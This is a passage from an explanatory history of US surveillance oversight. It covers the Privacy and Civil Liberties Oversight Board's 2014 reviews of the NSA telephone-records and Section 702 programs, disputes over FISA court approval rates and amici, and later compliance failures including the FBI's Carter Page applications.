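In August 2007, a month after Davis testified, Congress made the Board an independent agency. Congress deleted the wording about serving at the President's pleasure and under his supervision, gave members six-year terms and required Senate confirmation for all five. The Board now had to inform the public as well as Congress, and its reports to Congress had to include minority views.

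Congress did not, however, specify that members could be removed only for cause. In the Brennan Center's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellees* (2025), eleven lawmakers argued that removal at will would bring back the White House influence the redesign was meant to end. The timing supports their account of what Congress wanted. But Congress had written explicit removal limits for other agencies and could have added one here when it deleted the old rule. Nobody tested what the omission meant until President Trump removed three members in 2025.

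### Four and a half years without members

The new law ended the sitting members' terms on January 30, 2008. No successors took office until August 2012, when Rachel Brand, Elisebeth Collins Cook, James Dempsey and Patricia Wald joined as part-time members. President Obama first nominated David Medine as chairman in December 2011, but the Senate did not confirm him until May 2013. The law protected the Board from White House editing, but it did not force a President to nominate members or the Senate to vote on them.

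Medine took office on May 29, 2013, a week before *The Guardian* published the first of Snowden's documents. The part-time members had already chosen the 2008 law that created Section 702 as a priority. Although the Board already had a right of access to files, it took up the telephone program only after the leak, when thirteen senators asked for an investigation and President Obama met with the Board.

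### What the Board saw

The members and their small staff received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA, the Justice Department and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. NSA employees demonstrated the telephone database for them. The members and staff also read classified FISA court opinions, inspector general reports and documents on the program's results, and sent the agencies follow-up questions. The Board reported that the agencies cooperated fully throughout.

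The Board also heard from people who had no part in the FISA court's proceedings, including technologists, privacy advocates and telephone companies. It held some of these discussions in public, at a workshop in July 2013 and a hearing in November. At the hearing, the NSA's general counsel, Rajesh De, said that the greatest value probably came from the most recent three years of records, though the agency was keeping them for five years.

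Before publication, the Board let the intelligence agencies check its factual account of the program's effectiveness but did not show them its conclusions. It gave the White House its near-final conclusions in early January 2014 and presented them to the President on January 8, but this time nobody outside the Board edited the substance.

### Twelve success stories

After the leaks, intelligence officials listed 54 counterterrorism successes to which the two surveillance programs had contributed. Twelve involved telephone records collected under Section 215. For each of the twelve, the Board asked how the records had helped and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting particular people's records. The FBI can make such a request with a national security letter, a written demand that needs no judge's approval.

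The Board sorted the cases by seven possible benefits, and some cases counted under more than one.

| Possible benefit | Cases | What the Board concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no telephone link to the United States | 5 | Investigators could focus elsewhere, but these cases involved no threat to the country |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects | 7 | The FBI had nearly always obtained the information by other means |
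| Ranking urgent leads | 4 | The information did not help disrupt an attack |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 | The FBI might have found him anyway |
| Finding a known suspect inside the country | 0 | No known case |
| Discovering a plot | 0 | No known case |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 | No known case |

Officials had often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, which the NSA discovered by monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. Someone in the United States had sent the courier urgent questions about explosives. The FBI used a national security letter to identify the sender, Najibullah Zazi, and followed him from Colorado to New York. Zazi learned of the surveillance and abandoned the plot. The telephone program produced one concrete result, a previously unknown phone number used by Adis Medunjanin, an accomplice the FBI already knew about. Agents did not arrest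 Medunjanin until four months after the plot was discovered, so the speed of the NSA's database made no apparent difference.

The strongest example in the program's favor was the case of Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that a San Diego telephone number was indirectly linked to a Somali number associated with the terrorist group al-Shabaab. The FBI traced the San Diego number to Moalin and reopened an investigation of him from years earlier. A court convicted him and three other men in 2013 of sending the group money. The Board pointed out that the San Diego number had already come up in other FBI investigations. The NSA had also started from one specific Somali number, so a targeted request might have revealed the same link, though perhaps more slowly.

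The Board concluded that the program had never made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation" involving a threat to the United States.

Officials also argued that the program could have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers. In early 2000 he called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego, and the NSA listened without knowing where the calls came from. But the NSA knew the safe house's number, and the Board answered that the government could have asked American telephone companies which customers had been in contact with it. The CIA had also known that Mihdhar held a US visa and had not told the FBI.

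Some officials compared the program to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down. The Board replied that the program had given no warning of the subway plot or of two other attempted bombings, on an airliner in 2009 and in Times Square in 2010. These three failures do not rule out a success in some future emergency. But the agencies had chosen the twelve cases themselves, and presumably chose good ones, so the lack of a clear success among them is strong evidence that the program had achieved little.

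### Three votes to two

All five members supported ten of the twelve recommendations. They split three to two on whether the program was legal and whether to end it. Medine, Dempsey and Wald formed the majority. Brand and Cook, both Republicans who had served in President Bush's Justice Department, dissented.

The majority rejected the government's broad reading of "relevant" and found that the records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them. Defenders said Congress had accepted the program by extending Section 215 twice while the program was running. The majority answered that an extension cannot save an interpretation that contradicts the statute's words, because otherwise the public could not know what the law was or hold lawmakers responsible for it.

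All five members accepted that the government could rely on existing Fourth Amendment precedent for the program. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court had held that callers have no constitutional protection for the numbers they dial. The majority doubted that a case about one suspect's telephone settled the question for a whole country's records over several years. The dissenters saw no point in speculating about what the Supreme Court might do later.

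Brand called the question about the statute difficult and the government's reading reasonable. She noted that many judges had accepted that reading and argued that courts should settle the question, since the Board had no briefs from opposing lawyers. Her point about the Board's procedure was fair, but the FISA court judges whose approvals she cited had not heard from opposing lawyers either.

Both dissenters feared that declaring the program illegal years later would make intelligence officers too cautious. They also thought the majority had exaggerated the intrusion. The records carried no names, and Cook wrote that analysts looked at less than 0.0001 percent of individuals' information. But the rules allowed analysts to search far more than they had looked at, including the corporate store of earlier search results.

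Brand argued that the program's main benefit was immediate access to years of records during a future crisis. Cook thought the majority cared too much about whether the program had stopped an attack. She thought the program was useful for confirming other intelligence, setting priorities and ruling out threats. She also asked how the majority could call the program unauthorized and still let it continue for a transition period. The majority answered only that an immediate shutdown might be disruptive.

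Even so, Cook agreed that the government had not yet shown that the program, as designed, justified its risks to privacy. She and Brand joined the majority in recommending four immediate changes:

- The NSA should keep records for three years instead of five.
- Analysts should follow two hops from a seed instead of three.
- The NSA should send its findings of suspicion to the FISA court for review after running the searches.
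- Analysts should need the same suspicion before searching the corporate store.

The majority wanted the government to end the program and delete the records. It opposed handing the archive to a third party or requiring telephone companies to keep data longer for the government's use. The Board also recommended giving the FISA court outside legal views and publishing more of the court's opinions. It asked the Attorney General for the significant FISA court decisions that congressional committees already received. Brand and Cook refused to endorse the last recommendation, that the government publish its interpretation of any law that supports continuing surveillance of Americans. Brand wrote that a program can be lawful without the public knowing about it or its legal basis.

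### The July report on Section 702

The Board published its second study on July 2, 2014, after more briefings and another public hearing. This time it examined a program that collects the content of messages. The study covered both the upstream collection that had troubled Judge Bates and the larger part of the program, PRISM. Under PRISM, the government gives an internet company a target's email address or other identifier and receives the messages sent to or from it.

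All five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board agreed that Congress had authorized the core of the program and that this core was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The Board defined the core as collecting the messages of specific foreigners abroad who were likely to communicate foreign intelligence, under rules approved by the FISA court.

The members were less comfortable with three other features, which they thought brought the program close to the constitutional limit. The NSA was collecting an unknown and possibly large number of Americans' messages, and agencies could search those messages with U.S.-person queries. Upstream equipment also collected "about" communications, which mentioned a target's email address but were not to or from the target. The Board found that the statute could permissibly be read to allow "about" collection, and accepted that the NSA's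 technology could not exclude such messages without losing many that targets had sent or received.

The evidence of results was much better for Section 702 than for the telephone program. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism contained information from Section 702, and the share had risen every year. The Board credited the program with identifying previously unknown terrorists and playing a key role in disrupting specific plots. Of the 54 successes on the officials' list, 42 did not involve Section 215, and all 42 involved Section 702.

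The ten recommendations would tighten the program without ending any part of it. NSA analysts would have to explain in writing why they expected a target to yield foreign intelligence. NSA and CIA analysts would need a statement of facts before making a U.S.-person query. The Board also asked the FBI to rewrite its rules, because they did not clearly show how often agents' routine searches included Section 702 data. The FISA court would receive random samples of targeting decisions and of the NSA's and CIA's query terms, so judges could check some of the agencies' work themselves. Where security allowed, the NSA would publish five yearly counts to help show how many Americans' communications it collected and used.

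The members disagreed about how strictly to control searches for information about Americans. Medine and Wald wanted the FISA court to approve each identifier in advance, except in emergencies. Brand and Cook saw little intrusion in searching data that the FBI already held, and they feared that limits would cause it to miss links between ordinary crimes and foreign threats. They would have required a supervisor's approval before an agent without special training read the results, and approval from senior Justice Department officials before anyone used the results in an ordinary criminal case. Dempsey joined neither statement, so neither plan had a majority.

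Critics thought the Board had been too lenient. The digital rights group Access Now complained in *PCLOB report fails to consider the rights of non-U.S. persons* that the Board had proposed no reforms to protect foreigners, the people the program targets. The Board had deferred most of that subject to a separate review of a presidential directive on foreigners' privacy.

### Why the Board disagreed with the judges

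A FISA court judge had to decide whether the government's application met the law, and Section 215 did not require the government to show that the program had ever worked. Judge Walton had relied on officials' sworn statements that it was vital. But the Board could ask for the cases behind that claim and check them against the FBI's other sources.

The Board also had more time than the FISA court and heard from the program's critics. Judge Howard signed the 2006 order one day after the date on the government's legal memorandum, while the Board had about seven months. Former FISA court judges told the Board that they were comfortable hearing only from the government about individual warrants, but that opposing views would have greatly helped them with new programs.

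But even with more time and argument, people reached different answers. In December 2013 two federal trial judges ruled on the telephone program in public cases with lawyers on both sides. One found it probably unconstitutional, and eleven days later the other upheld it. Brand and Cook saw the same evidence as the rest of the Board and still found the government's reading reasonable. If one member of the majority had agreed with them, the Board would not have called the program illegal. The Board's findings about the twelve cases depended less on who its members were. Brand and Cook measured value differently, but neither named a plot that the program had stopped.

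The Board had fewer objections to Section 702. Congress had debated that law in public, and its text described the basic program. Analysts targeted particular foreigners, and Brand (2016) stressed this difference when she told senators that the Board had rejected the label "bulk" for this collection. Judge Bates had also forced the NSA to correct its handling of bundled messages three years before the Board's report.

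The milder verdict may also reflect what the Board could measure. It had good evidence of the program's benefits, but the government could not say how many Americans' messages the program collected. A high number might have changed the balance. The Board also studied counterterrorism more rigorously than the program's other uses, as its remit required. The blogger emptywheel, in *In Advance of USA Freedom and CISA Fights, PCLOB Pretends Section 702*, criticized the Board for leaving out the program's use against cyber targets, which she thought posed distinct privacy risks.

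### How bulk telephone collection ended

The first changes came before the Board published anything. On January 17, 2014, nine days after meeting its members, President Obama limited searches to two hops and said analysts would need a court's approval before using a seed, except in emergencies. The Board had recommended the same limit on hops but would have let the court review seeds afterwards. Obama also said he would move the archive out of government custody. The Board does not deserve all the credit, since a review group he had appointed had proposed reforms a month earlier.

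Congress took up the report quickly. The chairman presented the report's findings to the House Judiciary Committee (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*), and the Senate Judiciary Committee held a second hearing eight days later (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2014, *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). But the FISA court kept renewing the program.

On May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 did not authorize bulk collection. The American Civil Liberties Union had sued days after the first leak. The leaked order covered the ACLU's telephone company, so the ACLU could show that the government was collecting its records, which most surveillance targets cannot do. The appeals judges rejected the government's reading of "relevant" and overturned the New York trial judge's decision, but they did not rule on the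 constitutional question. They also declined to stop the program at once, because Congress was debating Section 215, which was due to expire on June 1.

Congress passed the USA Freedom Act on June 2, 2015, and bulk collection under Section 215 ended on November 28. Under the new law, telephone companies kept the records, and the government needed a court order based on a specific search term to obtain records up to two hops from that term. As the Board had advised, Congress did not require the companies to keep records longer.

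The eleven lawmakers in the Brennan Center brief called the Board's report instrumental in this decision. They were defending the Board in court, so they had a reason to emphasize its influence. Congress also had the leak, the appeals ruling and the approaching deadline to consider. The Board contributed by testing the officials' success stories against classified files and publishing the result, which made it harder to argue that ending the program would be dangerous. The Board noted in a later report that wider scrutiny of the legal theory began only after the public learned of the program.

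For its Section 702 study, the Board asked the intelligence agencies to declassify facts, and they released many. Courts could then discuss the program in public opinions, as the appeals judges did in *Hasbajrami*. *Brief of Peter Swire as Amicus Curiae Supporting Plaintiffs-Appellees* (Swire, 2025) cites a 2021 appeals ruling, *United States v. Muhtorov*, as another decision that relied on the Board's work. Swire, a professor who had served on President Obama's review group, also noted that Congress later amended Section 702 significantly.

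### The limits of advice

The telephone program ran for 22 months after the Board called it illegal. When the report came out, the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* reported that little was expected to change immediately, because the Board could not enforce its findings. Judge Bates had got new rules for upstream collection in less than a month, because the law let him refuse the certification.

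Both 2014 reports also went through classification review before publication. The Board said the resulting changes did not affect its analysis or recommendations, so this was a much lighter control than the White House editing of 2007. Readers could not check the Board's statement because they could not see what the reviewers had removed. Snowden had already exposed both programs, which gave the Board an unusual advantage. In January 2014 it observed that nearly all the government's recent disclosures concerned programs that had already leaked. The Board published a lot about these two programs, but that does not show it could have done the same for a program that was still entirely secret.

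In December 2015 Congress narrowed the Board's access by passing the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2016, under which the Board's statute gives it no authority to obtain information about covert action. Covert action means operations to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, so the Board kept its right to examine surveillance programs like the two it had studied. But a secret CIA operation to kill a terrorist abroad could be both counterterrorism and covert action. Agencies may still choose to share information about covert action with the Board, but the Board can no longer demand it.

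## 2013 to 2015: the dispute over approval rates and the arrival of outside lawyers

The leaks that led the Board to study the telephone program also drew attention to the FISA court, which had approved it. According to Conor Clarke's essay *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, federal agencies sent the court 33,900 requests from 1979 to 2012 and the judges refused eleven, an approval rate of 99.97 percent.

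Critics took the approval rate as proof that the judges approved whatever they received. Laura Donohue, a Georgetown law professor, told the Senate in 2013 that it raised a "serious question" about whether the court was doing the job Congress had given it. The "rubber stamp" label later spread from privacy advocates to House Republicans, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

### Judge Walton's reply

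Judge Walton, who had dealt with the alert list in 2009, was the court's presiding judge by 2013. In his *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley, Committee on the Judiciary* (2013), he explained that most of the bargaining took place before the government filed anything counted in the statistics.

The government normally had to send the court a draft at least seven days before it wanted a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checked the draft, often telephoned the Justice Department with questions, and wrote an analysis for the judge that listed any weaknesses. The judge read both documents and reached a preliminary view, which the staff lawyer passed on to the government. The government could then add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or abandon it. The Attorney General's yearly statistics covered only final applications, so they excluded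 drafts that the government abandoned after a warning.

In a second letter, *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley, Committee on the Judiciary* (2013), Walton reported that 24.4 percent of the matters submitted from July to September 2013 had changed in substance because of the court's questions or actions. He excluded typographical corrections and thought the three months were typical. He also warned that it could be a "judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

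The law professor Stephen Vladeck, quoted by the technology news outlet CIO, called Walton's data "practically useless" without a better sense of what the judges were demanding. Walton's figure covered changes that protect somebody, such as making the FBI drop one of three telephone numbers, as well as changes that may only improve the paperwork, such as adding another paragraph of evidence. KBIA (2013), a public radio station, pointed out that the letters could also support the critics, because the court's staff sometimes met government lawyers two or three times a week.

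Walton also wrote that judges approved criminal wiretaps at a higher rate than the FISA court approved its applications. Those judges turned down five of 13,593 applications from 2008 through 2012, or 0.037 percent. The FISA court's long-run totals don't support his claim. It refused 0.032 percent of applications, so the two rates are practically the same.

### Two official counts of the same cases

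In 2015 Congress required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish its own yearly figures, which now appear in its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The office counts a change that the court brought about at the draft stage as a modification, and it counts a denial if the government abandons a draft because a judge would not approve it. In a partial denial, the judge approved some targets, places or methods and refused others.

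The Department of Justice (2026) reported the newest figures, for 2025, in a letter to Congress. This table compares the 2024 and 2025 figures for applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches.

| Court administrators' count | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications decided | 307 | 257 |
| Granted without substantive change | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
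| Denied in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |

The Justice Department's own count for 2025 gives a very different impression, with 254 final applications, no refusals, and changes to the proposed orders in only eight of the electronic surveillance cases. The administrators recorded all three of that year's applications for business records as modified, while the Department recorded none of them as modified.

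The gap between the two sets of figures dates from the start of the dispute. According to a Lawfare article, the Department's figures for 2013 showed 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance, with none denied and 34 modified, or about 2 percent. That same year, Walton reported 24.4 percent for one quarter. The Department's figures alone therefore leave out most of the court's influence. The Department now makes this point itself in its 2026 letter, which describes the administrators' figures as reflecting "robust interaction" between the government and the court.

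The administrators' count includes changes to the order a judge signs, such as a shorter duration, a new reporting duty or stricter minimization rules, but not facts the FBI adds to support probable cause in response to a judge's questions. Walton's measure did include such additions, so his 24.4 percent is not directly comparable with the later figures.

### Why a strict court and a lax court can look alike

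Suppose the FBI wants to watch 1,000 people in a year and has strong evidence against 800 of them and weak evidence against the other 200.

In a hypothetical example, the government has 800 strong cases and 200 weak ones, and a strict court refuses every weak request. After a few years the government's lawyers know this, so they drop 199 of the weak cases and file one by mistake. The court approves 800 of their 801 applications, or 99.9 percent.

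If the court is lax, the lawyers file all 1,000 applications, and the court turns down only one of the weak ones. Its approval rate is also 99.9 percent, but the FBI is watching 199 people on weak evidence.

Three further kinds of data would help to tell these courts apart:

- **Abandoned requests.** The strict court's agency drops 199 cases before filing and the lax court's agency drops none. The reasons matter too, since careful Justice Department lawyers might drop weak cases whatever the judges do.
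- **The content of the changes.** A record of which targets, methods and days of surveillance the judges removed would answer Vladeck's objection.
- **An audit of approved applications.** If inspectors compared 100 randomly chosen approvals with the FBI's case files, they would find about 20 weak cases under the lax court and none under the strict one.

The audit would be the most useful because it would also expose false statements in affidavits, which can lead even a judge who applies the law strictly to approve surveillance that the true facts would not support.

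The newest figures are ambiguous in the same way. Judges changed or refused 26 percent of applications in 2024 and 39 percent in 2025. The judges may have become stricter, or the government may have sent them weaker drafts.

### Clarke's case against the approval rate

Clarke argued that agencies choose which requests to file and have little reason to file ones they expect to lose. An application takes time, and a refusal embarrasses lawyers who must return to the same judges. After 33,900 requests, the government also has a good idea of how the judges will rule on the next one. When the government is unsure, the court's staff tells it whether the judge is inclined to approve the request.

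If this is right, other courts that hear only one side should show similar rates, and Clarke found that they do. Judges approved 99.93 percent of 50,419 criminal wiretap requests between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for warrants that let police search a place and tell the owner later. Rates were lower outside law enforcement, at about 90 percent for domestic abuse restraining orders in Connecticut and 92 percent for requests to reexamine patents. In those proceedings, however, the other side can usually be heard later.

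James Carr, a former FISA court judge, wrote in the *New York Times* that the court approved so many applications because the law set a low standard of probable cause. Clarke replied that criminal wiretaps have to meet a higher standard and judges approve them just as often. He used the same comparison against the theory that Republican appointees made the court lenient, since the judges who approve criminal wiretaps at a similar rate are a more politically mixed group.

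This is a convincing argument against using the approval rate as evidence that the court was lax, but it doesn't show that the court was strict. Judges who approve criminal wiretaps may also be too trusting. Clarke found that objection credible but replied that it applies to all one-sided hearings. He also acknowledged that criminal wiretaps may get more scrutiny later, at trial.

Clarke's theory also depends on government lawyers knowing the rules in advance. They could not have known the rules when the government first asked to collect internet metadata or telephone records in bulk, because no court had ruled on such a request. The 2006 telephone order affected more Americans than thousands of ordinary warrants, yet it counted as one approval in the yearly totals. Clarke thought critics should judge what the court approves and worry about its secrecy and the lack of a lawyer arguing against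 the government. He expected the approval rate to stay near 100 percent even after good reforms.

### Is approving a program a judge's job?

Elizabeth Goitein and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, made a more basic complaint in *What Went Wrong With the FISA Court* (2015). They argued that approving programs had taken the judges out of their normal role altogether.

In 1978, critics of the planned FISA court objected that judges may decide only real disputes. The Justice Department admitted that one-sided hearings raised a difficult question, but compared them to ordinary warrant proceedings. Each application would name a target whose interests obviously conflicted with the government's, and the judge would apply the law to the facts of that case.

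Goitein and Patel argued that Section 702 ended the similarity to ordinary police warrants, because no police department can ask a judge for permission to carry out an unlimited number of searches over the next year under general rules. James Robertson, who served on the FISA court from 2002 to 2005, said its role in such programs "is not adjudication, it is approval". In his foreword to their report, he praised the court's judges and staff and blamed the statute's "mission creep".

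Their second objection was that a judge who reads a rule in advance may be able to say that some uses of it would be lawful, but not that every use will be. The 2009 targeting rules, for instance, told NSA analysts to decide whether someone was a foreigner abroad from "the totality of the circumstances", and gave examples of information they might use. With most laws, a person whom officials treat unlawfully can later go to court with the facts, but the targets of secret surveillance rarely can.

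Telephone and internet companies could have brought some challenges, but they had little reason to. Walton's July letter described only one company, Yahoo, that had contested a surveillance directive before the court. Yahoo refused to comply with directives it received in 2007 under the law that preceded Section 702, and the court heard from both sides and ruled in April 2008. According to Goitein and Patel, no company ever challenged an order to hand over telephone records in bulk.

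Judges do consider some facts when they approve these rules. Judge Bates's 2011 ruling on bundled messages depended on how the NSA's equipment worked. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge first decided whether the Section 702 rules were lawful as written and then whether the agencies were likely to apply them lawfully. But the agencies supply most of the evidence on the second question.

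Goitein and Patel wanted Congress to end the court's approval of whole surveillance programs and require the government to get a judge's permission whenever it seeks messages or information involving Americans. This would restore the court's original job of ruling on individual cases. But the rule would be hard to apply to foreign targets, because an analyst often can't know in advance whether a foreigner will write to an American.

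### The amicus system

Most reformers in Congress wanted something more modest, a lawyer who could argue against the government. In January 2014, President Obama endorsed outside advocates for significant cases, and the Board recommended that the court hear outside legal views. Judge Bates, writing to Congress on behalf of the judiciary, opposed a permanent advocate. He argued that judges should decide when they needed help, and that an advocate who could not talk to the target would add little to an ordinary warrant case.

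Congress largely followed the judges' preference. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 created a panel that Chin, in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes as five part-time outside lawyers with security clearances. A FISA court judge must appoint an amicus when an application involves "a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate. The judge also decides whether the question is novel, and may appoint an amicus in any other case.

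Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the amicus may see the application, earlier rulings and any other material the judge considers relevant, but the government can withhold privileged information. An amicus therefore has no right comparable to the Board's right to request an agency's files. The statute allows an amicus to argue for privacy and civil liberties, explain technical matters or advise on any other point the judge raises, so an amicus need not oppose the government.

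Unlike the government, an amicus who loses cannot appeal, and can only hope that the judge refers the question to the court of review.

The 2015 law also dealt with secret legal interpretations by requiring the Director of National Intelligence to review each significant opinion for declassification and publish as much as practicable. Officials may black out passages or, if they consider it necessary for national security, release a summary instead. Publication has become much faster. The public waited seven years for the court's first explanation of the telephone program and almost two years for Judge Bates's 2011 ruling. The government released three important opinions from early 2025 about six months after the judges issued them.

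The panel has also changed. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists ten people, including two lawyers who joined in February 2026. Four are technologists, which the judges did not have when they were trying to understand the alert list. Donohue, who had criticized the approval rate before the Senate, has been on the list since November 2015.

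### What the outside lawyers have changed

Judges appoint amici in few cases, though often in important ones. In 2024 the two FISA courts made seven appointments of five people, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which counts two amici in one case as two appointments. The FISA court received 352 applications that year, not counting Section 702 certifications. No judge that year decided that an appointment would be inappropriate.

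Disputes over Section 702 show what an amicus can and cannot do. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2022), a law review study, covers decisions from 2015 and 2018 and a 2019 appeal. In 2015 an amicus objected to the FBI searching Section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes. Judge Thomas Hogan rejected the argument and approved the rules, but required the FBI to report some of these searches.

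Three years later, the amici won a dispute over the FBI's record-keeping. Congress had required agencies to record every U.S.-person query, but the FBI's system did not separate these from other queries. The government argued that its records were good enough. The amici disagreed, and in October 2018 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FBI's procedures broke the law. He also adopted the amici's suggestion that FBI employees explain in writing why a U.S.-person query was justified before reading the messages it found. The government appealed, but in 2019 the court of review upheld the ruling on record-keeping, and the FBI changed its procedures. This is the clearest case of amici changing a result, because the judge used a specific remedy they had proposed.

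A law Congress passed in 2024 requires a judge who reviews a Section 702 certification or its rules to appoint an amicus, even if the review raises no new legal questions, unless the judge finds that an appointment would be inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay. The same law expanded the program's subject matter to include drug trafficking, which soon led to a dispute.

The government asked to target foreigners abroad who were likely to have information about the international trade in illegal opioids and cocaine, whether or not they had any link to a foreign power. If one of them ran a shipping business with many American customers, the NSA would collect many messages that had nothing to do with drugs. Under the statute, information about an American counts as foreign intelligence only if it is "necessary" to protect the country, while information about a foreigner need only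 "relate" to that aim.

In February 2025 the judge held that the NSA's and CIA's rules for keeping and searching the messages had to include the stricter test. The agencies rewrote the rules and the court approved them in April, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced (ODNI, 2025). Two amici, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, took part in the case.

An amicus also took part in January 2025, when a judge refused an FBI application to use a classified surveillance technique. According to an earlier ODNI release (2025), the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the places or facilities it wanted to monitor. The judges might have reached both results without an amicus, so the rulings are weaker evidence of the amici's influence than the 2018 case. The January refusal does not appear in the Justice Department's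 count for 2025, perhaps because the government filed the application in 2024 or never submitted a final version.

Amici have to work quickly. When the government renewed its three main certifications in January 2025, the judge again appointed Jeffress and Mayo and asked them whether the drug provision created problems for those rules too. They had three weeks to write their brief, and the government replied nine days later. The judge approved the certifications on March 18, the last day of the 60-day period the law allows when an amicus takes part.

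Amici mostly answer legal questions, and ordinary applications to watch one person rarely raise new ones. No amicus took part when the FBI applied to watch Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and that case depended on whether the FBI had told the judges the truth.

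## 2016 to 2024: errors that came to light late

The Page applications were one of several cases between 2016 and 2024 in which the FISA court learned late that an agency had misled it or broken its rules. Inspectors general and Justice Department lawyers, not the judges, found the errors. The Board had no quorum for almost two of those years. When it returned to Section 702 in 2023, its members disagreed about how to respond to the errors.

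### Searches the NSA had agreed not to make

When Judge Bates approved the NSA's revised rules for bundled messages in November 2011, he relied heavily on a new ban that stopped analysts from searching upstream data with the email address or other identifier of a known American.

Analysts broke the ban anyway. The NSA's inspector general checked searches from the first three months of 2015, but only on some of the agency's systems and only those about Americans abroad whom the government was already targeting under other sections of the law. Even this narrow check found violations, and the agency's compliance office then found more in later months of 2015 and in 2016. The government blacked out the totals, but it told the court that the problem seemed widespread in every period under review.

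Judge Rosemary Collyer held a hearing on October 4, 2016, on that year's certifications and on earlier violations. The government did not mention the two reviews, although the inspector general's report was already nine months old. Officials told the court about the problem on October 24, two days before Collyer had to rule. At a second hearing on October 26, she blamed the omission on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and called the matter "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue".

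The NSA attributed most of the searches to human error, but its software made those errors easy to make. Some tools searched several databases at once and included upstream data unless the analyst opted out. Collyer thought analysts should have to opt in. In January 2017 the agency was still trying to list all the systems its staff could use to search the data.

To keep pressure on the government, Collyer extended her deadline only to the end of January and then to April 28, a month earlier than the government wanted. The previous year's certifications stayed in force, so collection continued. On March 30 the government proposed to end "about" collection, in which it took messages that merely mentioned a target's address, and to destroy most of the upstream data it already held. Collyer approved the new rules in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's opinion of April 26, 2017. She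 also lifted the ban on U.S.-person queries of upstream data, because the narrower collection would no longer bring in the bundles that had troubled Judge Bates.

In 2011 the court had allowed "about" collection partly because the government said it could get some valuable messages in no other way. The Board accepted a similar technical argument in 2014. The argument may have been true, but neither overseer had measured how valuable those messages were. In 2017 the NSA ended "about" collection when it could not follow the rules for it, and presumably lost some of those messages.

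Collyer still deferred to the government on the value of intelligence. In the same opinion, she let the National Counterterrorism Center, which analyzes terrorism reporting from all the agencies, receive unprocessed Section 702 messages for the first time. The government gave one example of the center using unprocessed data from other kinds of surveillance, and she wrote that "one would hope" there were many more. She was stricter about upstream data. The government had offered to notify the court before sharing it unprocessed with other agencies, but she required it to submit new rules for approval first.

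Judges had repeatedly complained about late notice of violations, according to *FISA Violations*, a critical summary of the program's compliance record. In this case, self-reporting worked inside the NSA, where two offices found the problem and began to measure it, but it broke down when the agency had to tell the judge.

### What the FBI left out about Carter Page

In October 2016 the FBI asked the FISA court to approve surveillance of Carter Page, whom it suspected of acting as an agent of Russia. The court approved that application and three renewals, each signed by a different judge, and the surveillance lasted almost a year.

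Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, began a review in March 2018 at the request of members of Congress and the Attorney General. His staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed more than a hundred people. His office's *Review of Four FISA Applications and Other Aspects of the FBI's Crossfire* (2019) identified at least 17 significant errors or omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

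Three of them show why a judge could not have noticed:

- Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI left this out, although it cited such dealings as grounds for suspicion.
- The applications relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer doing research paid for by Democrats. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI an account that conflicted with parts of those reports, but the later renewals did not disclose the conflict.
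- Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email so that it said Page had not been a source for the other agency. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

In each case the missing fact was in the government's own records, and the application made sense without it.

Republicans saw the errors as proof that the FBI had acted against the Trump campaign for political reasons. Horowitz found no evidence that political bias led the FBI to open the investigation, as the conservative magazine National Review reported. He also found that agents fell far short of an FBI policy that every fact in an application be "scrupulously accurate", and he did not accept their explanations for the errors. He explained his methods and findings to a Senate committee nine days after the report was published (Horowitz (2019), in *DOJ OIG FISA Report*).

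The Justice Department had told the court about some of the omissions in July 2018 but maintained that the applications were still good enough. After the inspector general's report, it conceded that at least the last two had lacked probable cause. Judge James Boasberg wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* (2020) that the court had learned of the misstatements "thanks in large part" to the inspector general.

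In December 2019 Judge Collyer publicly gave the FBI about three weeks to explain how it would make its applications reliable. Boasberg then appointed an amicus to assess the FBI's answer and required the government to account for what it had done with the information about Page. In March 2020 he barred FBI and Justice Department officials from preparing surveillance applications if they were under disciplinary or criminal review for their work on earlier ones. The judges had responded in much the same way to the 75 faulty applications in 2000, when they demanded new procedures and barred one agent.

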